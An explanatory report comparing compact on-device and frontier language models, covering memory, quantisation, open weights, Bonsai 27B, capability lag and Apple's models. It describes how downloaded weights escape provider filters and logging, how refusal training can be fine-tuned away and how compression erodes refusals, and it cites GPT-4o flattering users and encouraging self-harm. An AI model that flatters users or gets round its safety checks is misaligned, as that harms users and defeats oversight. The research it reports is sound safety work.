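# Compact On-Device Models and Large Frontier Models: Economics, Users and Safety

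## What separates a compact model from a frontier model

A compact model is a language model small enough to run on a phone, a laptop or a single consumer graphics card. A frontier model is one of the most capable general models at a given time. Its developer trains and runs it in data centres and sells access to it, mainly to businesses. Google's Gemma models are compact, while the best-known frontier models are Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT. Both kinds work on the same principles and differ mainly in scale. Scale has a lot to do with who pays for the computing, who uses the model and how much harm a user could do with it. It does not determine who controls the model, since some compact models are closed to outsiders and anyone may download some of the largest models.

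### Parameters, training and inference

A language model continues text by computing how likely each possible token (a word or piece of a word) is to come next, picking one, adding it to the text and repeating the process. Nearly all of this work consists of multiplying by a fixed set of numbers, called the model's parameters or weights. The developer sets the weights during training by running the model over an enormous body of text and repeatedly adjusting them so that the actual next token would have scored slightly higher. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter version of its Llama 3 model on 15 trillion tokens, according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026), a survey of the chips that train and run such models.

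Inference means running a trained model, which leaves its weights unchanged. "On-device" refers only to inference, so a model that runs offline on a phone was still trained in a data centre. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) divides the hardware by task: data centres do the main training, desktop graphics cards can fine-tune and run small models, and phones and laptops run them.

### Why memory decides what a device can run

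To produce one token, a processor has to read every weight that takes part in the computation. Flash storage delivers data too slowly for that, so the weights ordinarily have to sit in working memory, meaning the RAM of a phone or laptop or the memory on a graphics card. The room they take follows from two numbers:

memory in bytes = parameters × bits per weight ÷ 8

A model with 3 billion parameters stored at 4 bits each needs 1.5 gigabytes (GB), because 3 billion × 4 ÷ 8 = 1.5 billion bytes. At 16 bits, a common precision for published weights, it needs 6 GB.

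Those 4.5 GB matter a great deal on consumer devices. *Punching Above Their Weight* (Sood and Savelka, 2026) lists 8 GB of memory for the iPhone 17, 12 GB for the iPhone 17 Pro, 16 GB for the Pixel 10 Pro and the basic MacBook Air, and 32 GB for Nvidia's desktop RTX 5090 graphics card. A phone's operating system and apps share that memory, so the 16-bit version would nearly fill the iPhone 17's, while the 4-bit version would leave most of it free. Amazon's Ergo, released on 1 December 2026, has 1.1 trillion parameters (ABC Money, *Amazon launches Ergo, a 1.1 trillion-parameter open AI model*, 2026). At 4 bits its weights would take 550 GB, more than four times the memory of the best-equipped MacBook Pro on Sood and Savelka's list.

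The formula covers only the weights. During a conversation, the device also stores intermediate results for every token so far to avoid recomputing them. This store, called the key-value cache, grows in proportion to the length of the text. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, Patel and Singh calculate that it takes about 0.5 GB at 4,000 tokens and 17.2 GB at 128,000, which is more than the 16 GB that the weights themselves take at 16 bits. A device that handles short questions easily can therefore run out of memory on a long document.

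Quantisation means storing each weight in fewer bits. At 4 bits a weight can take only sixteen different values, so the software rounds each weight to the nearest one and keeps a shared scale factor for each group of weights. Google says the largest model in its Gemma 4 family, which has 31 billion parameters, needs 69.9 GB of memory at 16 bits and 17.5 GB at 4 bits, including 20% for overhead. At the smaller size, the model can run on a gaming card instead of a data-centre chip. Patel and Singh describe the loss of accuracy at 3 or 4 bits as minimal for the better methods. Google says compressing a finished model can lower its quality, so it also offers versions that went through simulated rounding during training, which lets the weights adjust to it. Google says these versions perform almost as well as the originals.

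### Why memory also limits speed

A model that fits may still be slow. For each new token the processor has to fetch the weights from memory again, and fetching takes longer than the arithmetic. The speed of a single conversation therefore has a ceiling:

tokens per second ≈ memory bandwidth ÷ size of the weights

Memory bandwidth, the amount of data that memory can deliver in a second, limits a model's speed because the chip must read the model's weights to generate each token. An 8-billion-parameter model at 4 bits occupies 4 GB. Patel and Singh put a flagship phone's bandwidth at about 77 GB a second, which caps the model at 19 tokens a second. Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip, delivers 3,350 GB a second, which raises the cap to 838. Real speeds are lower on both because these caps leave out the key-value cache and other overheads. Shrinking the weights from 16 bits to 4 raises the cap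 fourfold, but a faster AI processor in the phone would not raise it. Fetching data also uses roughly a thousand times as much energy as computing with it, according to figures that Patel and Singh cite, and a phone has only one to ten watts available.

A second advantage of data centres is that a server can answer many people at once, fetching each weight a single time and using it for all of them. *MNN-AECS* (2025), a study of energy use on mobile devices, notes that a phone normally serves one person with one request. The phone therefore can't spread each fetch over several requests. The operator of a busy server can also spread the cost of an expensive chip over many customers, while a phone's owner has already paid for hardware that sits idle most of the day.

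When a model's weights do not fit in memory, the device has to stream part of them from storage for every token. *LazyWeights* (2026) includes this streaming time in its estimate of the time per token, calculating it as the bytes streamed divided by the storage speed. For a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on a small edge board, the streaming time outweighed everything else.

### How developers get more out of a small model

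In distillation, a "student" model learns to reproduce a usually larger "teacher" model's answers to many prompts, or the probabilities behind those answers. *Little Brains, Big Feats* (2026) identifies compression and distillation as the dominant ways of making compact models, so many compact models owe part of their ability to a frontier model. For example, the newsletter item *Large-Model AI for Apple Devices* describes Apple's current models as distilled from Google's Gemini, though Apple writes only of a collaboration with Google.

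Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, usually on a small, specialised set of examples. Sood and Savelka fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B, a 1.7-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Alibaba, to score possible answers instead of writing them out. Its accuracy rose from 59% to 91% on HellaSwag, a test in which the model picks the most sensible continuation of a described scene. This was higher than the published results of GPT-3, a 2020 model about a hundred times as large. The comparison favours the small model because it was trained on about 40,000 training examples for the same test, while GPT-3 was given a handful at most. Still, the result shows that a compact model can perform very well on one narrow task.

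A mixture-of-experts model has many more parameters than it uses for each token. Parts of the network consist of parallel blocks, called experts, and a small router selects a few of them for each token. Ergo, for example, has 1.1 trillion parameters in total and 55 billion active per token. The active count determines how much the machine has to compute and fetch, and therefore how fast the model runs. Memory use depends on the total, because the router may select different experts for the next token. Google's Gemma 4 26B activates only 4 billion parameters per token, yet Google lists 14.4 GB for it at 4 bits, not far below the 17.5 GB for the 31-billion-parameter model, which uses all its weights for every token.

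Mixture-of-experts designs suit data centres better than phones, where memory is scarcer than compute. Patel and Singh knew of no such design that was practical within 8 GB and ten watts. Apple works around the memory limit on its most capable devices by keeping a 20-billion-parameter model in flash storage and choosing the experts once per prompt, with occasional changes, instead of once per token.

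### Size, place and control

"Small" refers to a model's size, "local" to where it runs, and "open" to who holds its weights, though people often use the three words interchangeably. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model, whereas the developer of a closed model does not release them for others to use or alter.

An "open-weight" release includes less than an "open-source" one. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) reserve "open-source" for releases that also include the code and the training data, without which nobody can rebuild the model from scratch. Hardly any well-known models meet that standard. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the account of its training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. Licences can add further restrictions. Amazon's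 licence for Ergo, for example, restricts resale by companies with more than $20 million in annual revenue.

Large closed models are the easiest to recognise because customers can use them only through a provider. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists eight that appeared within ten days that month. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that one of them, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, then took first place on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a widely cited ranking.

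| Kind | Example | Parameters | Where it runs | Who holds the weights | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compact, closed | Apple's AFM 3 Core | 3 billion | Apple devices | Apple, which ships them inside its operating systems | Apple |
| Compact, open-weight | Gemma 4 31B | 31 billion | One consumer graphics card at 4 bits, or any server | Anyone who downloads them | Google |
| Large, open-weight | Amazon's Ergo | 1.1 trillion, 55 billion active | Amazon's cloud or a customer's own servers | Anyone who downloads them | ABC Money |
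| Large, closed | Claude Fable 5.2 | Undisclosed | Servers of Anthropic and its cloud partners | Anthropic | TecAdmin |

A company can rent Ergo through Bedrock, Amazon's cloud service, which means sending its prompts to Amazon, or avoid this by installing the model on its own machines. The Apple model is also an odd case, because its weights are stored on millions of phones and only the protection built into the device keeps them closed. Semiconductor Engineering's *Small Language Models Create New Security Risks* quotes a manager at the chip-design firm Synopsys, who says consumer devices lack the professional perimeter defences of a data centre, and a chip maker, who describes encrypting the weights in memory to prevent theft.

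### What a provider can do, and what it loses

A company that runs a model on its own servers handles every request. This gives it powers that go well beyond the training of the model:

- It can filter, using separate classifiers that check prompts and answers and block harmful ones.
- It can log use and search the logs for signs of abuse spread over many requests.
- It can check who its customers are, and close the accounts of those who break its rules.
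- It can give different customers different versions. Anthropic offers Claude Mythos 5.2, which is Fable 5.2 with fewer safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, only to organisations that it has vetted.
- It can patch the model or its filters for everyone at the same moment.
- It can withdraw the model.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) illustrates the last two powers with two OpenAI models. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, then restored the previous version after outside evaluators found that the updated model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over 3 million downloads a month. Taking down the official copy of an open-weight model slows its spread, but existing copies still work.

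Developers also lose their other controls over a model once its weights are downloaded. Anyone running the weights can switch off the filters that came with them, and the developer receives no logs and has no account to close. Mistral published the weights of its trillion-parameter Large 4 in October 2026 and claimed that the model refused 96.6% of harmful requests, the highest rate of any open model by its own figures. It also warned, as the Russian technology site iXBT reported in *Mistral открыла веса ИИ-модели с триллионом параметров* (2026), that the weights do not include the protections on its servers and that anyone hosting the model needs to supply their own.

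The refusals that Mistral trained into the model come with it, but the user can remove them. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* reports that current protections of this kind can be undone in minutes with a few dozen training examples. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data is harder to undo, since the user then has to teach the model something it never learned. In joint work with the research group EleutherAI and the University of Oxford, the institute found such filtering more than ten times as effective against hostile fine-tuning as defences added after training. Casper and colleagues report that filtering has worked for whole fields of science but much less well for general tendencies such as toxicity, and that nobody yet knows how far it can separate offensive hacking from defensive security.

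Many users welcome the loss of central control. Outside researchers can examine the internals of an open-weight model, and a hospital or law firm can keep its documents on site. *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier* (2026) cautions that running a model locally does not guarantee privacy, because the software around it may keep logs or send usage data home. A provider also cannot retire a model that a customer has already downloaded, whereas Anthropic promises to keep Fable 5.2 available only until November 2027.

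A compact closed model is in between. Apple can replace the model on a phone through a software update, as a provider can replace a model on its own servers, but it has no server log of prompts processed only on the phone.

### Where "compact" ends

There is no agreed boundary between compact and frontier models. Sood and Savelka found studies of "small" language models with upper limits of 5 billion, 9 billion and about 30 billion parameters. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025) instead defines a model as small if it fits on a common consumer device and answers one user fast enough to be practical, which in 2025 covered most models under 10 billion parameters. *Collaborative Language Models for Semantic IoT Data Processing* (2026) also finds no universal threshold.

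The hardware test is the better one, and in 2026 it puts the limit for a compact model at about 40 billion parameters. At 4 bits per weight, a model of that size takes 20 GB, which leaves 12 GB of a 32 GB graphics card for the key-value cache and everything else. This limit will not last, because a card with twice the memory would roughly double it, as would a good way of storing weights in 2 bits.

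A parameter count can also understate how much memory a model needs. Google's smallest Gemma 4 model has 2 billion "effective" parameters but needs 11.4 GB at 16 bits because it also stores large lookup tables. That is more than twice what the formula gives, even with Google's overhead added. Closed frontier models usually have no official parameter count.

Size is a reasonable measure of ability among models of the same family and date. The untuned Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 8 billion parameters averaged 41%, 69% and 83% on Sood and Savelka's five tests. Size is a poor measure across generations because developers now train small models for much longer. Several legal thresholds are based on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. A common estimate of it is six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. By that estimate, the 8-billion-parameter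 Llama 3 took about 7.2 × 10²³ operations, more than twice the 3.1 × 10²³ for GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters.

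## Bonsai 27B and how soon frontier ability reaches consumer hardware

In July 2026 PrismML, a company founded by Caltech researchers, released Bonsai 27B, a model with 27 billion parameters that fits on an iPhone. Models of that size are normally far too large for a phone. PrismML made it by compressing Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, and anyone can download it. The gap between Bonsai 27B and frontier models depends on how much ability was lost in compression and how far behind Qwen3.6-27B already was.

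### From 54 gigabytes to 3.9

At 16 bits per weight, 27 billion parameters take 54 GB. At 4 bits they should take 13.5 GB, but PrismML's *Announcing Bonsai 27B* (2026) gives 18 GB for a good 4-bit build. The model's download page, PrismML's *Ternary Bonsai 27B gguf*, lists the build at 17.6 GB, with an average of 5.2 bits per weight rather than 4. Shared scale factors account for some of the extra bits, and builds of this kind also keep some weights at higher precision to protect quality.

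The smaller version of Bonsai allows each weight only two values, −1 and +1. Every 128 weights share one 16-bit scale factor:

1 + 16 ÷ 128 = 1.125 bits per weight

For the model's 27.3 billion language weights, this comes to 3.84 GB, and PrismML lists 3.9 GB. The larger version is ternary, meaning that a weight can also be zero. A choice among three values carries about 1.585 bits, so with the scale factor each weight takes 1.71 bits in theory, and the whole model 5.9 GB. PrismML's current software uses two bits for each ternary value, or 2.125 with the scale factor, which raises the actual size to about 7.2 GB. *Breaking the 1.58-bit Barrier for Ternary LLMs* (2026), a study of more compact storage formats, confirms the 2.125 bits per weight and shows that packing five ternary values into each byte would reduce that to 1.75.

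PrismML says that an iPhone with 12 GB of memory lets a single app use about 6 GB, so only the 3.9 GB version of Bonsai 27B fits. On other devices, buffers and intermediate results took about 1.3 GB more. If the phone needs the same, about 0.8 GB remains for the key-value cache. Qwen3.6-27B needs relatively little memory for this cache because only 16 of its 64 layers keep one that grows with the text. PrismML's laptop measurements imply that the cache takes about 0.07 GB per thousand tokens, so the phone would have room for roughly 12,000 tokens, or about four times as many if the cache were stored at 4 bits.

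Speed is a tighter limit. According to PrismML's white paper, as reported in The Decoder's *Bonsai 27B is a full open reasoning model*, an iPhone 17 Pro Max generates about 11 tokens a second and uses one percent of its battery for every 672 tokens. The chip slowed slightly after a little over five minutes. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and some average 20,000 tokens per response. At PrismML's rates, such a response would take half an hour and use 30% of the battery.

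### What the compression cost

PrismML tested the original and both compressed versions on 15 benchmarks, with the models reasoning at length before each answer. The tests ran on data-centre chips, so the scores don't reflect a phone's limits on time and battery.

| Skill | Original, 54 GB | Ternary, 5.9 GB | 1-bit, 3.9 GB | Loss at 1 bit, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 95.3 | 93.4 | 91.7 | 3.6 |
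| Coding | 88.7 | 86.0 | 81.9 | 6.8 |
| Knowledge and science | 83.1 | 77.0 | 73.4 | 9.7 |
| Following instructions | 78.4 | 71.8 | 65.8 | 12.6 |
| Images | 72.6 | 65.2 | 59.6 | 13.0 |
| Using tools | 80.0 | 74.0 | 66.0 | 14.0 |
| All 15 benchmarks | 85.0 | 80.5 | 76.1 | 8.9 |

PrismML says the two versions keep 95% and 90% of the original's performance and that tool calling "stays within a few points of full precision". But its own table shows that the phone version lost 14 points on tool use, more than on any other skill. The loss in mathematics is small partly because some of the tests are easy. The ternary version matched the original on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems on which both score above 95%, but scored 87.5 against the original's 93.3 on the 2026 problems from AIME, a hard American competition.

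Ordinary compression does better at moderate sizes and much worse at small ones. The 17.6 GB build scored 84.99, almost the same as the original's 85.07. A conventional "2-bit" build, which is actually 2.8 bits and 9.4 GB, dropped to 72.7. It still scored 88.9 on MMLU-Redux, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, but only 57.5 on the 2026 AIME problems. Someone who tried it on a few factual questions might not notice that its longer reasoning had become much worse. If PrismML's numbers are right, its 1-bit version beats this build with less than half the memory.

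There seem to be no independent tests of Bonsai's ability. The Decoder reports that Apple and other companies are trying the models, and outside researchers have measured how compactly the weights are stored, but that doesn't measure how well the model works. The comparison on the download page includes only models of 27 and 31 billion parameters. A phone owner would want to know whether Bonsai performs better than a model that was small from the start, since a model with about 7 billion parameters at an ordinary 4-bit setting takes up the same 3.9 GB.

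### How Epoch AI measured the lag

Even a perfect copy of Qwen3.6-27B would be behind the frontier. The research organisation Epoch AI estimated that the leading open models that fit on one top gaming graphics card, its standard for consumer hardware, matched the frontier of 6 to 12 months earlier. Its data end in August 2025.

Epoch first worked out which models fit in a graphics card's memory. It assumed 0.54 bytes per parameter, which is typical for 4-bit models, plus 6.6 gibibytes (GiB, about 7% larger than a gigabyte) for the cache of an 8,000-token text and 2 GiB for overheads. Nvidia's RTX 5090 has 29.8 GiB of memory, enough for a model of about 40 billion parameters. Epoch set the limit for the older RTX 4090 at 28 billion.

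The limit depends heavily on the assumptions. Epoch notes that a 20,000-token answer would need 15 GiB of cache. Under the same formula, that much cache would lower the limit to about 25 billion parameters. A model with Qwen3.6-27B's design needs only about half a gigabyte of cache for 8,000 tokens, which would raise the limit above 50 billion.

Epoch then compared scores on four measures. GPQA Diamond consists of difficult science questions, and MMLU-Pro of multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects. The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index combines several tests, including those two. LM Arena ranks models by users' votes between two answers to the same prompt. For each measure, Epoch drew separate trend lines through the record-setting compact and frontier models, then averaged the distance between the lines in months. For example, EXAONE 4.0 32B, a compact model from the South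 Korean company LG, scored 74% on GPQA Diamond in July 2025, close to the 75% that OpenAI's o1 had reached seven months before.

The average lag was 6.3 months on the Artificial Analysis index, 7.3 on MMLU-Pro, 7.4 on GPQA Diamond and 12.4 on LM Arena. The first three figures are not independent, because the index includes MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond. The main separate check is therefore LM Arena, which is based on users' votes and had the longest lag. Compact models were also catching up on LM Arena, gaining 125 points a year against 80 for frontier models.

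### The gap in 2026

Epoch does not appear to have repeated the study, but its Capabilities Index allows a rough update. The index combines many benchmarks into one scale on which GPT-5 scores 150. In the Epoch AI data of 1 September 2026, the best model that clearly fits the 40-billion limit is Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B, a close relative of the model behind Bonsai. Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B scores 145.0 and was released in April 2026. The first frontier model to score higher, OpenAI's o3, was released exactly one year earlier.

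Bonsai 27B is only one model, so it is weak evidence of a trend. Epoch's 90% interval for its score runs from 142.1 to 148.1, which corresponds to a lag of 10 to 15 months against Epoch's trend line for the frontier. This does not show that the lag has doubled from the six months at the lower end of the older estimate, because that estimate used a different measure. On Epoch's index, OpenAI's compact gpt-oss-20b scored 136.8 in August 2025, level with a frontier model from eleven months earlier and well below o1, which was then eight months old. A lag of about a year in 2026 is at most a modest increase on that.

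The frontier has also advanced since April. Claude Fable 5, the highest scorer in the September data, reached 162.5 in June, 17.5 points above Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B. That is about 15 months of progress, since the frontier gains about 14 points a year. Anthropic has since released Fable 5.2. A constant lag means that compact models keep improving without closing the gap. For someone with a fixed task, such as sorting invoices, the gap stops mattering once a compact model is good enough, but it still matters where people compete and the better model wins.

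### Why large open models arrive sooner

Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 157.3 on the same index in July 2026. The first frontier model to score higher was GPT-5.4 Pro in March, so the best open model of any size was a little over four months behind. Epoch had earlier estimated this lag at 5 to 22 months.

| Open-weight model | Released | Score | First frontier model above it | Released | Lag |
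|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B, fits one gaming card | April 2026 | 145.0 | o3 | April 2025 | 12 months |
| Kimi K3, best of any size | July 2026 | 157.3 | GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | 4 months |

The two lags differ because only the first is limited to models that fit on one card. Open-weight models of all sizes include the compact ones, so on the same measure the lag for all sizes can't be longer than the lag for compact models. Requiring a model to fit on one card adds about eight months to the lag.

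A developer has exclusive control over a level of ability for roughly four months before other organisations can download something comparable and run it on servers they own or rent. It takes roughly twelve months before one person can run it at home, without relying on a cloud company. The shorter lag is the right one for estimating what a well-funded group could do. Both lags may be different for a particular skill, such as finding flaws in software.

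Models that run on a phone are further behind the frontier than models that run on a gaming card. The 1-bit Bonsai has no score on Epoch's index, but it is made from a model of the same generation as Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B, and the compression needed to fit it on a phone lowers its benchmark score by about a tenth.

### A 145-billion-parameter model on a laptop

Epoch counted only models whose weights fit entirely on the card. It noted that moving some weights to other memory would allow larger models but usually slow them down. Edge0 (2026) claims to have avoided most of that slowdown. In November 2026 it released Edge0-145B, a mixture-of-experts model with 145 billion parameters, of which about 10 billion are active at each step. Edge0 says the model runs on a laptop such as a MacBook Pro at more than 80 tokens a second, with peak memory use of 29 GB.

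Edge0 keeps the most frequently used experts in the graphics processor's memory, a library of about 40 GB in the computer's main memory, and another 48 GB of vocabulary data on disk until the model needs it. Groups of 64 experts share two large matrices, so each expert stores only a small set of its own weights. The 29 GB peak cannot include the whole 40 GB library, so it presumably counts only part of the memory in use.

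These figures, and the claims that the model rivals some frontier systems, come from the developer's internal testing. Edge0 has published the weights and the software, so others can check the results. If the reported speed is accurate, defining "compact" as up to 40 billion parameters would exclude a model that runs on a laptop. A definition based on the device would include it, but would need to specify how much memory and disk space a consumer device has.

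### From scores to real work

Epoch AI warns that the real lag may be longer than the measured one, because developers are more likely to optimise small open models for particular benchmarks. Cersosimo (2026), in *Democratizing AI with Small Language Models*, gives an idea of how much this can raise a score. He wrote a multiple-choice test of 1,085 questions and fine-tuned several models on part of it. On 108 held-back questions, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model gained 27 points and the 1.7-billion-parameter SmolLM2 gained 26. The questions were all variations on 158 basic ones, so the held-back questions probably resembled the training examples closely. Cersosimo limits his conclusions to structured tasks like this one, and the models' gains would be a poor guide to their performance on other tasks.

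Developers of well-known compact models could inflate test scores by choosing training data that resembles the tests, though the effect would be weaker than that of training on the tests themselves. This would fit Epoch's finding that the lag is longer in users' votes than in exam scores, but users may simply value qualities that exams do not measure.

Agents depend heavily on the skills that Bonsai lost most. PrismML points out that an agent may call its model hundreds of times for one job, with each call building on the last. Small differences in reliability therefore compound. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake, and at 98% the chance falls to 13%. The real decline is less steep because agents can notice and repair some errors, although this also takes ability.

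On τ²-Bench, which tests tool use in conversations with a simulated customer, even the ternary version's score fell from 82.9 to 73.6. PrismML concedes that long coding jobs, in which an agent edits many files and tests and repairs its own work, are "not yet a strong target". Such jobs are a major reason businesses buy frontier models. Epoch's four measures from 2025 include little of this work, so a model that is a year behind the frontier on them could be further behind as an agent.

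The lag still matters for safety. Many harmful uses need only a competent answer or a convincing text, and the model size needed for a given score keeps falling.

### What compression does to refusals

Compression can also change a model's behaviour in ways that ability tests do not show. Developers usually test the full-precision model for how reliably it refuses harmful requests, but people at home run a compressed copy that a third party may have made. Any change in refusals matters mostly to ordinary users and to companies that build products on compressed copies, since attackers can fine-tune the refusals away anyway.

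In *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, Kadadekar (2026) tested six models of up to about 7 billion parameters in 51 combinations of model and precision. In ten of them, answer quality held roughly steady or improved while the refusal rate fell by 11 to 68 percentage points. The worst case was a 1-billion-parameter Llama model compressed to 4 bits with GPTQ, a widely used method. Seven of the ten came from GPTQ or a similar method called AWQ. The common "Q4_K_M" format, also nominally 4 bits, changed the refusal rate by less than 3 points in every model. Other AI models judged the answers, and a second judge confirmed all ten cases.

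Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, looked for the cause. He registered the main tests in advance and compared three chat models of 3 to 4 billion parameters with their 4-bit copies. In one experiment, he supplied the first eight tokens of a compliant answer and let the model continue. An AI judge rated 18% of Qwen2.5-3B's continuations as harmful at full precision and 24% at 4 bits, and human labels showed a larger increase. In the other experiment, the models received prompts written to get around their refusals. The 4-bit copy of Llama-3.2-3B complied with 35% of them, against 45% for the original. It also refused more harmless requests written in the same style, so it had become more cautious in general but no better at recognising harm. The third model showed no significant change in either experiment.

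Kaya also shifted the weights at random, by the same overall amount as the rounding errors, and on average this had almost no effect. When he reversed the real rounding errors, the change in behaviour reversed too. The effect therefore comes from the exact pattern of errors in each copy, so two copies at the same number of bits can behave differently. This helps explain why studies disagree even about the same model. Kadadekar's AWQ copy of Llama-3.2-3B refused 23 points less often than the original, while Kaya's standard 4-bit copy refused more often.

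*Jagged Robustness* (Agnihotri, Xu and Vath, 2026) found similar unevenness in Qwen3-4B. At 4 bits, the model's compliance with requests to deceive rose from 43% to 54%. Its compliance with other harmful requests rose from 15% to 19%, which could be chance with 300 prompts. An AWQ copy complied with fewer of these requests than the original. Compliance appeared to rise from 57% to 78% in the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, but 42% of that copy's answers were repetitive nonsense, so much of the increase may reflect broken output more than greater willingness to comply.

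The key-value cache is a separate risk because software can compress it too. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) measured how often models refused 520 harmful requests with the cache at different precisions. At 4 bits, overall refusal rates barely changed, although Mistral-7B complied with 15% of the requests it had previously refused and refused others it had previously answered. At 2 bits, refusal rates fell sharply, from 99% to 8% for Google's Gemma-2-9B and from 93% to 41% for Llama-3.1-8B.

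PrismML uses a 4-bit cache for Bonsai and reports early success in reducing part of the cache towards less than 2 bits. None of PrismML's 15 benchmarks measures refusals.

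## Apple's on-device model and the consumer market

Few phone owners will install a model like Bonsai 27B themselves. They are more likely to use the compact model that came with their phone. Apple builds a 3-billion-parameter model into its operating systems, where it summarises notifications, rewrites text and does other small jobs at no extra charge. Apple had more than 2.5 billion active devices in January 2026, according to MacRumors' *Apple Reports Record-Setting 1Q 2026 Results* (2026), although only the newer ones can run the model.

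### The model on the phone

Apple's technical report *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025) gives the fullest description of its on-device model, though it covers the previous version. Apple stored most of the weights at 2 bits each, so 3 billion of them take about 0.75 GB, half as much as at 4 bits. At that size, the model can generate at most about 100 tokens a second on a flagship phone.

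Apple limited each weight to −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 or 1.5, multiplied by a scale factor, and simulated the rounding during training. It then trained small sets of extra weights, called adapters, to recover some of the lost quality. The finished model scored 64.4 on the MMLU knowledge test, compared with 67.8 for the 16-bit version. On IFEval, which tests instruction following, it scored 82.3, compared with 85.1. Apple also made the last 37.5% of the layers reuse the key-value cache of the earlier ones, which shrinks the cache by the same proportion and shortens the wait for the first word.

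Other adapters specialise the model for individual features. The model can summarise text, pick out names and dates or hold a short dialogue, but Apple says it is "not designed to be a chatbot for general world knowledge".

In June 2026, Apple announced a third generation of five models:

| Model | Where it runs | Main uses | Daily limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AFM 3 Core, 3 billion parameters | The device | Everyday text features | No |
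| AFM 3 Core Advanced, 20 billion, of which 1 to 4 billion active | Devices with at least 12 GB of memory | Dictation and spoken voices | No |
| AFM 3 Cloud | Servers with Apple chips | Longer and harder requests | Yes |
| ADM 3 Cloud (Image) | Servers with Apple chips | Making and editing images | Yes |
| AFM 3 Cloud Pro | Nvidia chips in Google's data centres | Complex reasoning and agents | Yes |

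Apple's own graders preferred AFM 3 Core to its predecessor on 45.6% of prompts, preferred the predecessor on 23.3%, and had no preference on almost a third. Apple published no benchmark scores with the announcement.

Google's part in these models is somewhat unclear. The Decoder's *Apple Intelligence gets a second shot with help from Google and Nvidia* (2026) reports that Amar Subramanya, who leads Apple's AI work, said Apple trained the four smaller models for its own chips and refined them with outputs from Gemini. *Apple's AI Reboot*, from the newsletter aicentral, repeats a Bloomberg report that Apple pays Google about $1 billion a year for a custom Gemini model with 1.2 trillion parameters. Neither company has confirmed those terms, and Apple presents AFM 3 Cloud Pro as its own model.

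### How harder requests reach a server

For Apple's own features, a component called the System Orchestrator decides whether the phone handles a request or passes it to a server. App developers make that choice themselves. Apple's *Adding server-side intelligence with Private Cloud Compute* advises them to start with the on-device model, which works offline and without usage limits but handles only about 4,000 tokens at a time and does no extended reasoning. The server model handles 32,000 tokens and can reason at three levels of effort. Developers can switch between the two by changing one line of code. Apple says they can also call outside models such as Claude and Gemini through the same framework, but that its privacy guarantees don't cover those requests.

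The framework can make the model answer in a fixed format. A developer of a recipe app, for example, could require a title and a list of ingredients, and the software would block any token that broke the pattern. This guarantees the format, but the ingredients may still be wrong.

Apple designed Private Cloud Compute, its system for running models on servers, so that users would not have to trust the server's operator as much as they normally do. The design requires that servers keep no user data after answering, that no employee have special access to a running machine, and that attackers be unable to single out one person's requests. Apple publishes the server software so that outside researchers can inspect it, and its devices send requests only to servers running software that Apple has cryptographically approved.

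Until June 2026 all these servers used Apple's chips. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* explains how the company extended the system to Google's data centres for its most demanding tasks. Apple keeps a permanent ledger of the Google hardware to make tampering in the supply chain harder. For the most sensitive components, it checks the software against hardware from at least two independent vendors. Apple also said it would phase in the full set of protections over the summer. According to a report published by Apple (2026), Ernst & Young examined the company's controls over setting up Private Cloud Compute for the year to 30 April 2026, which ended before the move to Google.

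### Who pays for an answer

Device sales pay for the on-device model. Products brought in $82.9 billion of Apple's $114.5 billion revenue in the September quarter of 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Apple CEO Calls Memory Pricing Unprecedented*. Apple pays to train each version, which then runs on the owner's phone and battery, so another million summaries cost Apple almost nothing. Apple earns nothing directly from those summaries, but it benefits if the features persuade someone to buy a new iPhone or keep the one they have.

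Apple does have to pay for each server request, so it offers its server models free only to small developers. Apple's *Accessing Private Cloud Compute* sets the limit at 2 million first-time downloads, and a developer who passes it has six months to move to another service. MacRumors' *Apple's Fine Print* (2026) reported on 9 September that Siri AI, Apple's rebuilt assistant, would have a daily limit for consumers, with more use available for a fee. Apple plans to charge the fee through iCloud+ subscriptions but had not announced prices by early November.

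The reported payment to Google of $1 billion a year would be small by comparison, at 40 cents for each of 2.5 billion devices. The figure per user of the new features must be higher, because many of those devices cannot run them.

Apple earns the same from an iPhone whether its owner asks for one summary a day or a hundred, whereas a company that sells access to a model earns more when people use it more. This gives Apple a strong reason to keep requests on the phone. Tim Cook, then its chief executive, called the ability to do so "sort of a competitive weapon", according to Fortune's *Tim Cook signed off on his final Apple earnings call* (2026). An analyst quoted by Fortune (2026) noted that Apple keeps generating cash without the enormous AI spending of its competitors.

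### The memory shortage

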